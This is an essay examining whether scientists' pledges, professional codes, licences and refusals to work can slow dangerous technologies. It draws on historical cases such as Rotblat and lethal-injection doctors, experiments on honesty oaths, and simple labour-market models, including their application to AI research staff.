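# Professional pledges and closed communities as restraints on dangerous technology

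## What does it mean to restrain a technology through the people who build it?

Governments usually try to control a dangerous technology by guarding enriched uranium, inspecting factories or signing treaties that limit stocks of weapons. Another approach is to restrain the people who can build the technology. If only a few people can build it, stopping them might delay it for everyone. The specialists can promise not to build it, or a state or guild can limit whom they may work for and talk to. Physicists and biologists have tried versions of this, and staff at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models) made their own appeals in 2026.

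Delaying a dangerous technology can be worthwhile even when it cannot be prevented. Joseph Rotblat (1995), in his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, conceded that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, but thought the world would be safer if they were dismantled, because rebuilding them would take a long time and the powers might settle their dispute in the meantime. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, similarly argued that people who fear a machine might seize control of the world should consider not building it, at least while the danger remains unclear.

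Restraining a technology through the people who build it depends on few people having the skill to do so. In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, a talk from October 1999, Bill Joy said that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had often required large-scale activity, such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, expected the powerful technologies of the next century to be small, portable and usable by small groups. His prediction is a good reason to doubt that an oath for scientists could work, although he is one of the best-known advocates of one.

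Specialists who refuse to work on a technology may slow it, stop one particular use of it, change a government's policy, or merely avoid contributing to it themselves. These results are easy to confuse. An engineer who leaves a missile firm for a hospital has certainly stopped contributing, but the missile may still fly on schedule.

### The instruments

A pledge is an individual's public promise not to do, or not to be paid for, a stated kind of work. Students who sign the pledge of the US Student Pugwash Group promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". A professional code is a professional body's written rules of conduct, with or without penalties. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing specialists, includes a duty to avoid harm. A licence is legal permission to practise, which an authority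 can withdraw for misconduct, as medical boards can withdraw a doctor's. Medicine has all three, which is why reformers often borrow from it. Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a legal scholar, proposed that AI engineers should vow like doctors to do no harm, because they have the actual power to shape AI.

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a line of research for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. In the summer of 1974, a group of researchers published an open letter asking colleagues to suspend work in genetic engineering (Genetic Literacy Project, *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology*, 2023). A closed community is a group of specialists whose membership, movement or communication with outsiders is restricted. One example was Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb.

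A norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Scientists long had a norm of sending information to any serious colleague who asked for it. The modern history of refusal more or less begins with a mathematician who broke that norm.

### Wiener, Rotblat and Joy

In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, Norbert Wiener (1947) refused a request for a paper he had written for the government during the war. The request came from a research scientist who was working on controlled missiles at an aircraft corporation. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced Wiener that providing scientific information was not necessarily an innocent act, and he thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain.

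Wiener did not expect his refusal to stop the missile. The corporation could apply for the paper to the government organisation that owned it, and he admitted that he could protest only "pro forma". The refusal gave him an occasion to raise the moral issue, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves how to answer any similar requests. In *Pure Science*, an article in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, James Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable and of limited utility, and noted that Wiener thought so too.

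The same year, Wiener raised a harder objection to refusing. His new field, cybernetics, dealt with control and communication in animals and machines, and he foresaw that it would lead to factories without workers. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) held that its founders could not choose to suppress it. Suppression would at most put the subject "into the hands of the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He advised them to help a large public understand the work and to keep their own efforts to fields remote from war, such as physiology. He had already tried explaining automation to American union officials, who listened intelligently but could take it no further. He called the hope of a good outcome "very slight". The book conflicts less with his letter than it seems to, since a scientist can withhold his own paper about a weapon even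 if he cannot stop others from developing a whole field.

Rotblat withheld his labour by leaving the bomb project. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined to keep Hitler from using such a weapon first. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became evident that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier that made him out to be a spy. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was going, so the official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

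In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, John Holdren described Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Others had shared Rotblat's original motive, and over the years he gathered their reasons for staying. Most often, they had wanted to know whether the calculations would prove correct. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He judged that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. The first test took place less than seven months after he sailed. There is no sign that his leaving changed the date of the test, and it could not sway his colleagues because he had to keep quiet about his reasons.

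Rotblat went into medical physics, which he said gave him "personal satisfaction", and pursued his political aims separately, chiefly through the Pugwash Conferences, international meetings of scientists on arms control. In his Nobel speech he read out a statement by Hans Bethe, who had directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe called on all scientists in all countries to stop work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat said the arms race would be over if they all did so. He also called for a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists and asked them to expose research that was hidden or misleadingly described, though he warned that whistleblowers might suffer severely. Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997) reported that he repeated the call for an oath at the Royal Society in London.

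In *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century*, Joseph Rotblat (1999) claimed fairly little for a scientists' oath alone. He thought it had at least symbolic value and hoped it might make young scientists think. He saw ethical codes as one way to slow the natural sciences in some areas, and preferred rules set by scientists to government restrictions. He also wanted committees of eminent scientists, working under each country's national academy and using internationally agreed criteria, to examine research projects for long-term harm.

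In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) because their products might copy themselves and a single person might release them. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity would give up certain lines of research altogether. To verify that laboratories had stopped, he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to have the courage to blow the whistle at high personal cost. Joy expected more of the oath than Rotblat did, because signers would also monitor the laboratories where they worked.

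Joy was less sure about the other mechanisms. Interviewed for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he argued that individuals could not be free to use anything so powerful, so their actions, the information, or the tools would have to be restricted. He raised the idea of secret patents but worried that they might make matters worse. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* describes a later version, close to a closed community, in which a guild could refuse to give a company genomic information.

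### Three routes to an effect

A refusal can work by withholding labour, by withholding knowledge, or by persuading the public or a government. Withholding labour matters when the project needs those particular people, and Bethe's appeal to scientists to withhold their skills depends on this condition. Withholding knowledge matters when outsiders cannot find it elsewhere or work it out themselves. Wiener admitted that his paper did not meet this condition. The fission results that physicists kept out of the journals around the start of the Second World War were more likely to meet it.

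People who refuse to build a technology can restrain it through persuasion even if they are few and easy to replace, provided someone with power listens. But that person then makes the decision, and the sign of success is a change of policy, since the laboratory may lose nothing when the refusers leave.

The routes can obstruct one another. By leaving silently, Rotblat withdrew his labor but gave up, for the time being, any chance of persuading others. Secrecy has a similar drawback, because the public cannot argue about work it has never heard of. Wiener feared that if the wartime restrictions on talk among scientists continued in peacetime, they would lead to the "total irresponsibility of the scientist", and he would not accept any censorship in which he had no part.

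Some critics think scientists should restrain a technology only through persuasion. The biologist Lewis Wolpert, replying to Rotblat in 2002, argued that reliable knowledge is ethically neutral and that ethical questions arise when someone applies it to make a product. He thought scientists should make their work and its possible uses public and leave the decision to elected representatives, because experts have no right to settle such questions for everyone else. He asked what people would have thought of physicists who refused on principle to build the bomb if Germany had then built one and won. This is a fair objection to a pledge that only one side signs, but it does not apply to Rotblat's own decision to leave the Manhattan Project, which he made once he believed Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

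### When does refusal become delay?

Withholding labour or knowledge can slow a technology substantially only if five conditions are met. Signers must keep their promise. Their employers must fail to replace them, whether by hiring someone else or by using a machine to do the work they refuse. The promise must cover enough of the capable people, outsiders must be unable to catch up quickly, and the arrangement must last.

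Even sincere signers can find a pledge hard to keep. In *Accelerating AI*, a law professor's critique of Joy, John McGinnis (2010) pointed out that scientists would struggle to obey an oath against dangerous AI research because they cannot predict which discoveries will advance the field. Wolpert gave the example of researchers in the 1960s who moved nuclei from the cells of older frogs into emptied eggs to learn whether genes switch off permanently as an embryo develops. The resulting frog was a clone, but this was incidental to them, so a pledge against cloning would have given them no warning. Loose wording creates the opposite problem, because almost anyone can sign. Wolpert read the student pledge as ruling out all work for the army or the defence industry, yet a weapons designer who believes in deterrence could sincerely say that he intends no harm.

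People who keep a pledge may also lose their jobs. *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* (Regan, 2000) describes an oath for scientists, engineers and executives from the Institute for Social Invention in London, which by the group's count 18 Nobel laureates had signed. Nigel Albery, writing for the institute, thought job loss was the most important obstacle. He hoped professional associations might put pressure on employers, and described a fund to finance alternative institutes for "refugee" scientists. Signing is easier for laureates than for the people whose labour a project currently needs, who are mostly younger and have rent to pay.

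McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse the oath because they did not share Joy's forecast, others to abandon it for the rewards of private industry, and governments to overrule it for defence reasons. He offered no record of oath-takers to support these predictions, but each describes a way coverage or compliance could fail. He added that AI research, unlike bomb-making, could happen in a garage. That is no longer true of the most capable models, which companies train in enormous data centres, so AI is closer to the bomb in this respect than he supposed.

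Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, set the strictest standard for how many developers a halt must bind. In Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he argued that relinquishment is useless unless it is 100 percent effective, since a halt that binds 99.99 percent of developers leaves the field to those who ignore it. Wiener had made nearly the same point about venal engineers. This is a strong argument that a partial halt cannot prevent a technology permanently, but a partial halt can still delay one, because the remaining developers may be slow. If the signers are 12 months ahead of everyone else and stop work for 24, and the outsiders continue at their old pace, the technology arrives 12 months late. Stopping for five years would not lengthen the delay, because it cannot exceed the signers' lead. The delay shrinks if outsiders hire the signers' former colleagues, and grows if they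 had relied on the signers' published results. Merkle's concern about who develops the technology first still applies, and a short delay may not be worthwhile if it gives careless developers the lead.

A conditional pledge, which takes effect only once a stated number of others have made the same promise, is one answer to the problem of coverage, but it doesn't ensure that people will keep the promise years later. Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because moral concepts "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts". If he was unsure of himself, a promise made at a peacetime graduation ceremony is weak evidence of how someone will act in a war. Douglas Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy thought the Pugwash meetings had begun roughly 15 years too late and that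 an arms race is very hard to end once it is under way.

### Delay compared with what?

The delay that a restraint causes is the time between when the technology would have arrived if nobody had held back and when it did arrive. Only the actual arrival date can be recorded, and if the technology never arrives, there is no date to record. A ten-year gap between an idea and a working machine does not by itself show that restraint caused a delay, since the machine might have taken ten years anyway.

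In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas defined restraint as a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. He found a surprising array of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. This is a useful corrective to fatalism, but it does not establish who or what did the restraining. Electric cars lost out to petrol ones early in the twentieth century, and whether that counts as restraint depends on whether buyers' tastes or weak batteries were to blame. Money also runs out and laws change, often in the same years that specialists are refusing to work on a technology.

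Historical records can make restraint look either rarer or more effective than it was. A firm that quietly drops a project leaves little for historians to find, so they probably miss some restraint. People who publicly refused to work on a technology write memoirs, and may credit themselves with a delay that a budget committee caused. A pause can also delay a technology by less time than the pause lasts, because the work goes faster when it resumes if instruments and neighbouring fields have kept improving.

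Evidence from close to the event helps show whether a refusal slowed the work. It includes whether the employer cancelled the work, moved it elsewhere, or replaced the people who refused within a month, and how fast similar laboratories progressed where nobody refused. A schedule drawn up before the refusal is about the best baseline available, though schedules slip for many other reasons.

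## Do oaths, codes and licences change what professionals do?

A pledge does not delay a technology if the people who sign it work on that technology anyway. Experiments on oaths mostly test whether people who promise to be honest then tell the truth, which is easier than giving up a job.

### Honesty oaths

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States in an online game about paying tax. Players did a timed task, sorting numbers into odd and even, and earned a penny for every second they had left, or £0.49 on average. They then reported their own earnings and paid 35 percent of the reported sum to the Red Cross as tax, so they could keep more by under-reporting. The researchers randomly assigned each player to see one of the oaths or, for 953 players, none.

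Players without an oath reported 82.3 percent of their earnings on average, and players with one reported 86.2 percent. The effect is 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much players varied), and psychologists usually call even 0.2 small.

The wording seemed to matter. The most successful oath referred specifically to reporting the final income from the sorting task. It raised the average by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, and 18.5 percent of players under-reported, compared with 31.3 percent without an oath. With an oath about earning the trust of fellow citizens, the average was 82.7 percent, almost the same as with no oath. In IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers, advised employers to avoid general pledges and spell out the behaviour they want.

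If he is right, a promise never to work on guided missiles should bind people better than the broadly worded Student Pugwash pledge. But the evidence is weaker than it seems. Ten of the 21 oaths clearly beat having no oath, but once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none clearly beat the plainest one, in which players simply declared that they would give honest information. The behavioural scientists who designed the study could not predict which oaths would do best, as their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07 with the results, close to random guessing.

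Other experiments have found effects of about this size or somewhat larger. An earlier review of 124 results, which Zickfeld and colleagues cite, put the average at 0.27 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced this to as little as 0.14. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a separate set of studies, reports an effect of 0.13, though in one of them the oath made people less honest.

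*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which one player sent another a message that could be true or false. Future managers sent dishonest messages 56 percent of the time with no oath and 41 percent of the time when they had the chance to sign one, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The oath reduced lies that profited the sender at the other player's expense much more than lies that profited both players. This is discouraging for pledges about technology, because an engineer who breaks one may well believe that everyone gains from the work.

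### Reading the code

Professional codes often require even less of people than an oath does, because a member may never have read the text. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about dilemmas at work and asked what they would do. Only 39 of the professionals already knew that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had a code. About half the participants read that their imaginary employer had built its culture on that code and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

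Among both students and professionals, the answers of those who had seen the code did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not on any of the 11 stories. In one story, a developer could stay late at the office or copy data to a personal hard drive and work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

So few people chose the worse option in that story that the code could have improved only a few answers. A sample of this size could also easily miss an effect as small as the one in the tax game, and both groups had just read that the company cared about ethics. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, at least on what developers say they would do, but does not rule out a modest one.

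Students who knew about a real scandal did answer differently. One story resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software made diesel cars meet pollution limits only during official tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the case said they would write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. The researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, so those who follow the news may have been more careful to begin with. Still, teaching engineers about particular disasters looks at least as promising as giving them a list of principles.

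### The Dutch bankers' oath

The best field evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the law has required everyone who works in finance to take an oath since January 2015. The oath includes a promise to "make the customer's interests central", and bankers can face discipline for breaking it. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, had 51 professional auditors pose as customers at 201 branches of two large banks. Each auditor claimed to have €12,000 in savings and to be considering a loan to buy an €8,000 car. A Dutch institute for household finance advised keeping about €3,800 in reserve, which left enough savings to buy the car, so a loan would mainly have benefited the bank.

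At a third of the branches, the customer began by asking about the purpose of the bankers' oath. Advisers favoured the loan over the savings in 29.9 percent of these visits, compared with 46.3 percent of ordinary visits. This drop of about 16 percentage points was smaller than the drop of about 26 points that Dutch regulators and policy experts had expected when the researchers surveyed them before the results were known.

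All the advisers had already sworn the oath, so the trial measured the effect of mentioning it and cannot show whether swearing it had improved their advice. When no one mentioned the oath, nearly half of the advisers still put the bank's product first. Asking about it led more advisers to give neutral advice but hardly changed the average strength of their recommendations.

At the remaining branches, customers asked how the bank protected its clients' interests but did not mention the oath. Advisers there favoured the loan in 35.8 percent of visits, not significantly different from the ordinary visits. The oath itself may therefore have influenced advisers, but they may also have thought that a customer who knew about it was more likely to file a complaint. When Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals to explain the result, 30 percent chose fear of a complaint and 25 percent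 chose a sense of moral obligation.

Advisers faced little risk of punishment in practice. The disciplinary body ruled in 3 cases in 2016 and 21 in 2019, in a country with about 87,000 bank employees. According to NL Times' *Loan officer suspended as first Banker's Oath violator*, the first banker it punished was a loan officer, who was suspended for six months for looking up customers' information without a business reason. Most banks would want to punish that anyway, so the case is weak evidence of how the oath works when a banker's duty conflicts with the bank's profits. In *Swearing to be a Good Banker*, Loonen and Rutgers (2017) surveyed bank employees and clients and found little trust in the oath, with employees especially opposed to it.

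### From honesty to giving up work

None of these people had to keep turning down well-paid work for years. A typical player in the tax game could gain about 17 pence by reporting no income. An engineer who refuses to work on weapons may give up a large part of their salary, and has to make the choice again whenever a recruiter calls.

The tax game also tested the effect of oaths over only a few minutes. Players who swore before the sorting task, which took at most two minutes, reported 85.0 percent of their earnings, compared with 87.4 percent for those who swore just before reporting. Zickfeld and colleagues considered this difference too small to matter, but they left open how long the effect of an oath lasts. A two-minute delay is no basis for predicting whether the effect would last or fade over ten years.

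Honesty is also easier to promise. Nearly everyone in the tax game knew what an honest answer was, and no employer pressed them to give a different one. Signers of a research pledge may struggle to tell which projects it covers, and their colleagues and managers may insist that it doesn't cover theirs. People also choose whether to sign a pledge, whereas the experimenters assigned oaths at random. Signers who avoid weapons work might have avoided it anyway, so their record would not show that the pledge had any effect.

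The tax game may underestimate the effect of pledges because its players were anonymous. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to a person's character or to the trust of others might work better when the decision is public. People who break a public pledge risk their reputation among colleagues, provided those colleagues remember the pledge and disapprove of breaking it.

### How a licence gives a code force

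McNamara and colleagues note that some of Volkswagen's software engineers objected to management about the cheating software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. A licence can give an engineer in that position more to lose by complying. If the law reserves certain work for licence holders and the profession's code forbids a practice, a board can end the career of an engineer who follows a manager's orders to do it. This strengthens the position of an engineer who refuses, because any licensed replacement would run the same risk.

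American law has never given software engineers much of this protection. Texas began to license them in 1998. The ACM opposed licensing the following year, arguing that engineers did not yet know enough about building reliable software for a licence to assure the public of anything. It thereby opposed a legal means of enforcing its own code of ethics. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but they can still work as programmers.

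Supporters of licensing software engineers developed a national exam. They included the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two bodies of the electrical engineers' institute IEEE, and the Texas licensing board, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, first offered the exam in 2013. In five sittings, 81 candidates took it, and the council dropped it after April 2019.

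One obstacle to licensing software engineers, according to IEEE-USA, was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. It probably mattered more that they could do the same job for the same employer without a licence. Most American states exempt engineers who work on their own company's products, so a large share of engineers are unlicensed even in older branches of engineering.

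### Sharma's proposal for AI engineers

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes a compulsory licence for engineers who build commercial AI products. To qualify, they would have to meet academic requirements at accredited universities and demonstrate their competence. Independent organisations would write and update a code of conduct and technical guidelines, and engineers who violated them could face penalties, suspension or the loss of their licence. Courts would judge an engineer's decisions by a malpractice standard, meaning the care customary in the profession, and outsiders harmed by a system could sue. The surgeon Dana Suskind also drew on medicine when she called for an oath for AI engineers in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025).

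Her main concern is careless work, such as the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to help hospitals with Covid-19, which later reviews found unready for real patients. But she also expects licensed engineers to refuse to build some systems. They might decline to supply facial recognition to police forces that do not train their officers to use it. She notes that only 5 percent of 200 FBI agents with access to such a system had completed the training. She thinks the profession is a better safeguard than regulation in such cases, because the government itself wants the technology.

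Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, is sceptical of a professional standard of care for AI engineers, because the field is new and its members have not agreed on what good practice is. Sharma replies that AI engineering should become a profession for exactly these reasons. The history of medicine gives her some support. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and doctors campaigned for compulsory licences as part of an effort to raise standards.

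Sharma's reply is more convincing for shoddy engineering than for dangerous technology. A profession can learn over time which ways of testing a medical tool are sound. But a malpractice standard is based on what competent colleagues customarily do, so if every leading company trains more powerful models each year, doing so meets the standard. To slow that work, the profession or a legislature would have to adopt a specific prohibition, and AI engineers do not agree that there should be one.

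Work can also move abroad, where a licensing board has no authority. This is easier for software developers than for bridge builders, who have to work where the bridge will stand. A company could train its models in another country unless its home government kept unlicensed products out of its market. Even that ban would do little about a system that a company built only for its own use.

Licences can also protect incumbents. Exams and degree requirements keep newcomers out, and established practitioners usually write the rules. Sharma expects licensing to weaken the dominant AI companies by giving their engineers a professional reason to resist orders. That seems plausible when one engineer disagrees with one manager, but those companies also employ many of the people best qualified to write the standards. If the barriers made engineers scarce, they might slow AI somewhat, but they would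 slow harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

### Doctors and lethal injection

Sharma cites the medical profession's refusal to carry out executions as a precedent. This is a useful test because doctors have a strong professional identity and can lose a great deal by breaking the rules. The American Medical Association (AMA) had opposed doctors' involvement in executions for decades because it regards medicine as a profession dedicated to preserving life. But the AMA is a voluntary association and does not issue licences. Some states still recruited doctors, including anaesthetists, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *American Board of Anesthesiologists Bars Participation in Executions* notes.

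States wanted anaesthetists for lethal injections because a prisoner whose anaesthetic failed could be in agony and unable to show it. The usual procedure followed the anaesthetic with a drug that paralyses the muscles, then one that stops the heart.

In February 2006 a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, ruled that California could execute Michael Morales with a three-drug injection only if a qualified expert made sure he was unconscious. Otherwise the state would have to use an anaesthetic alone. Two anaesthetists agreed to attend but withdrew shortly before the execution because they might have had to intervene if Morales woke up or appeared to be in pain. The state then chose to use the anaesthetic alone. Fogel required a licensed medical professional to inject it, and the prison could not find one in time.

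The two anaesthetists could halt the execution by refusing to take part, because a court had made expert participation a condition. California executed no one in the 13 years between their refusal and 2019, when Governor Gavin Newsom suspended executions. The refusal explains only the start of that period, and lawsuits over the state's injection procedure explain much of the rest.

The profession's penalties became more serious in February 2010, when a rule took effect under which anaesthetists who take part in a lethal injection may lose their certificate from the American Board of Anesthesiology, according to the board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014). The board took no position on the death penalty, and it is separate from the state authorities that license doctors. But an anaesthetist without its certificate could not work in most hospitals, according to KHN's *Anesthesiologist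 Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections*, and about half of the 35 states that performed executions required a doctor to be present.

In the Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011), two ethicists argue that taking away certificates goes too far, though they accept that a private group such as the AMA could censure or dismiss members who take part in executions. The difference between losing a certificate and losing membership matters for any profession considering a ban, because a doctor can practise without belonging to the AMA.

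Executions continued after 2010, partly because states could use other staff. Kentucky already relied on an emergency medical technician and a phlebotomist (someone trained to draw blood) to insert the needles, and the US Supreme Court upheld its procedure in 2008. The national associations of nurses and emergency medical technicians also opposed participation, but an execution team is small, so a state needs only a few willing people from very large occupations.

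States also changed their execution methods. In 2009 Ohio switched to a single large dose of anaesthetic. This removed the danger that a prisoner would be paralysed but conscious, which had been much of the reason for having an expert in the room. Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas in 2024 and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025, and neither method requires anyone to find a vein.

Governments can also weaken the penalties. North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had exceeded its authority, because state law required a doctor to be present. Many states also keep the identities of execution staff secret, so a board may never learn which doctors took part.

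The ban gave anaesthetists a strong reason to stay away, and the refusals in California stopped one execution, but the profession could not end lethal injection. It may have made some executions more painful by leaving them to less skilled staff. A government that wanted a new weapon would find it harder to replace the designers than a prison does to replace an anaesthetist, since a technician can learn to insert a needle fairly quickly. But the government could change the licensing law if the designers' profession forbade the work.

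## Does a refusal slow the work if someone else can be hired?

Prisons that could not get doctors used technicians instead. Someone who expects to be replaced in this way may conclude that refusing would achieve nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In his example, a scientist accepts that his country would do better not to research chemical weapons but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he does not.

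The argument that someone else would do the work anyway seems to excuse far too much, since someone will always agree to be a hired killer or a torturer. Yet consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, find it hard to reject. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) explains that they can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, and that in these cases no single person's act seems to make one.

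### Glover's replies

Glover thought the common answer, asking what would happen if everyone behaved like the scientist, did not help. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that a fair version of the question has to include every fact that affects the outcome. If all qualified biologists accepted such jobs whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise accept them, the same research would take place.

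Glover put more weight on the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research to do instead, which the person who takes the job might never have done. Colleagues who respect him may come to think less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also encourage more refusals, much as votes for a small party can persuade other people that it could win. Glover called this a spiral and admitted that it is often impossible to predict where one will start.

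These effects can be too weak to matter. Glover imagined a scientist with a large family, little influence on his colleagues and almost no chance of other work, and conceded that the balance might favour this scientist taking the job. The scientist could still refuse on what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, which accepts that evil may come into the world, but not through oneself. Glover admired people who live this way but thought the principle gave too much weight to keeping one's own hands clean, often at other people's expense.

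People on a large project may also say that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any one villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that small contributions to a harm count as fractions of it, not as zero. By this reasoning, an engineer whose work gets a missile finished an hour sooner is responsible for that hour. The story does not cover the case in which the engineer's replacement would have saved the same hour.

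### The labour market

A replacement is rarely as good, as quick to start and as cheap as the person who refused. The employer presumably preferred the first candidate, and a newcomer needs time to learn the work. If many people refuse, the employer also has to pay more to attract others. A simple model of the labour market shows how large these effects might be.

Suppose a share f of the people able to do some kind of work promise not to do it, and keep the promise whatever the pay. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which employers reduce the number of jobs when pay rises by 1 percent. If w is the wage, supply is proportional to (1 − f) × w^s and demand to w^(−d). Setting them equal gives the effect of the refusal:

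- Employment is multiplied by (1 − f)^(d/(s+d)).
- The wage is multiplied by (1 − f)^(−1/(s+d)).

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real market. Suppose a fifth of the workers refuse (f = 0.2) and d = 0.5. If s = 1, employment falls by about 7 percent, pay rises by 16 percent, and replacements make up for nearly two thirds of the people lost. If s = 0.2, because the skill is rare and slow to learn, employment falls by about 15 percent and pay rises by about 37 percent. Replacements then make up for only about a quarter of the loss, and the employer's total wage bill is 17 percent higher for a smaller staff.

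Over a few months, employers can probably replace few of the people who refuse, since nobody can train a weapons physicist in that time. Over ten years, higher pay can draw students into the field, so the refusal slows the work less as time passes.

The employer's determination matters as much as the supply of workers. A government at war, or a company that thinks it is in a race, may hire almost regardless of pay. If d is only 0.1 and s is still 0.2, pay more than doubles but employment falls by 7 percent. Higher pay also makes the promise harder to keep, because the more people sign, the more each of them could earn by breaking it. The model leaves out this effect by assuming that everyone who signs keeps the promise.

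The model also assumes that the refusers are as productive as everyone else and that all workers earn the same wage. For a given number of refusers, the loss is larger if they include the few people who know how to make a design work, and smaller if they are mostly people nobody was about to hire, such as retired laureates.

### From staff to output

A company that loses 15 percent of its research staff may lose less than 15 percent of its research output, because AI research also uses computing power, which the company keeps when people leave. How far computing power can make up for missing researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, a company can easily use more of one in place of the other. When σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

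*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It measured how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that computing power replaces people fairly easily. When the paper allowed for experiments that need more computing power as the leading models grow, σ fell to about zero, which means that computing power hardly replaces people at all.

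The data cannot show which is right. The headcounts included product and operations staff as well as researchers, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses a middle value, a σ of 1, for scientists and computing power.

Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on researchers and computing power, and its computing power stays fixed. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 1, research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so losing 15 percent of them reduces output by about 8 percent. A project that would have taken 12 months takes about 13. The result is nearly the same for any σ between 0.5 and 2.58.

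The value of σ makes a large difference only if most researchers leave. Losing 80 percent of them reduces output by 46 percent if σ is 2.58 and by 67 percent if it is 0.5. If σ is zero, the effect depends on which input was scarce. Output falls by the full 80 percent if researchers were scarce, but if chips were, some researchers could leave without reducing output.

These figures are based on the assumptions that staff size and the value of computing power are independent, and that each researcher adds as much to progress in a large team as in a small one. But a company that can easily use chips instead of people will also hire fewer people when pay rises. Whitfill and Wu allow for diminishing returns when many people work at once, which would make the delay shorter.

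### Who takes the jobs

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that people demand extra pay for disreputable work, and used this to explain the high earnings of opera singers and dancers. Tobacco companies now list difficulty in recruiting among the risks they report to shareholders. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested Smith's idea with Swiss wage records, a survey and two laboratory experiments.

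In the Swiss records, industries that people rated as more immoral paid higher wages, even after the researchers allowed for many differences between workers and jobs. The experiments are useful because these industries may also differ in ways that aren't in the records. Participants stated the lowest wage they would accept for a task, and the researchers set the number of jobs. The immoral version of the task required a dishonest statement and reduced donations to socially useful organisations. The neutral version was almost identical but involved no dishonesty or harm. Other participants learned who had taken the jobs.

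Wages stayed higher for the immoral task even as people gained experience in the market. People who had shown less concern about acting immorally on a separate measure were more likely to get the job, but only when the job was immoral. This is good evidence that some people will give up money to avoid such work. It also means the employer fills the jobs with people who mind the work less.

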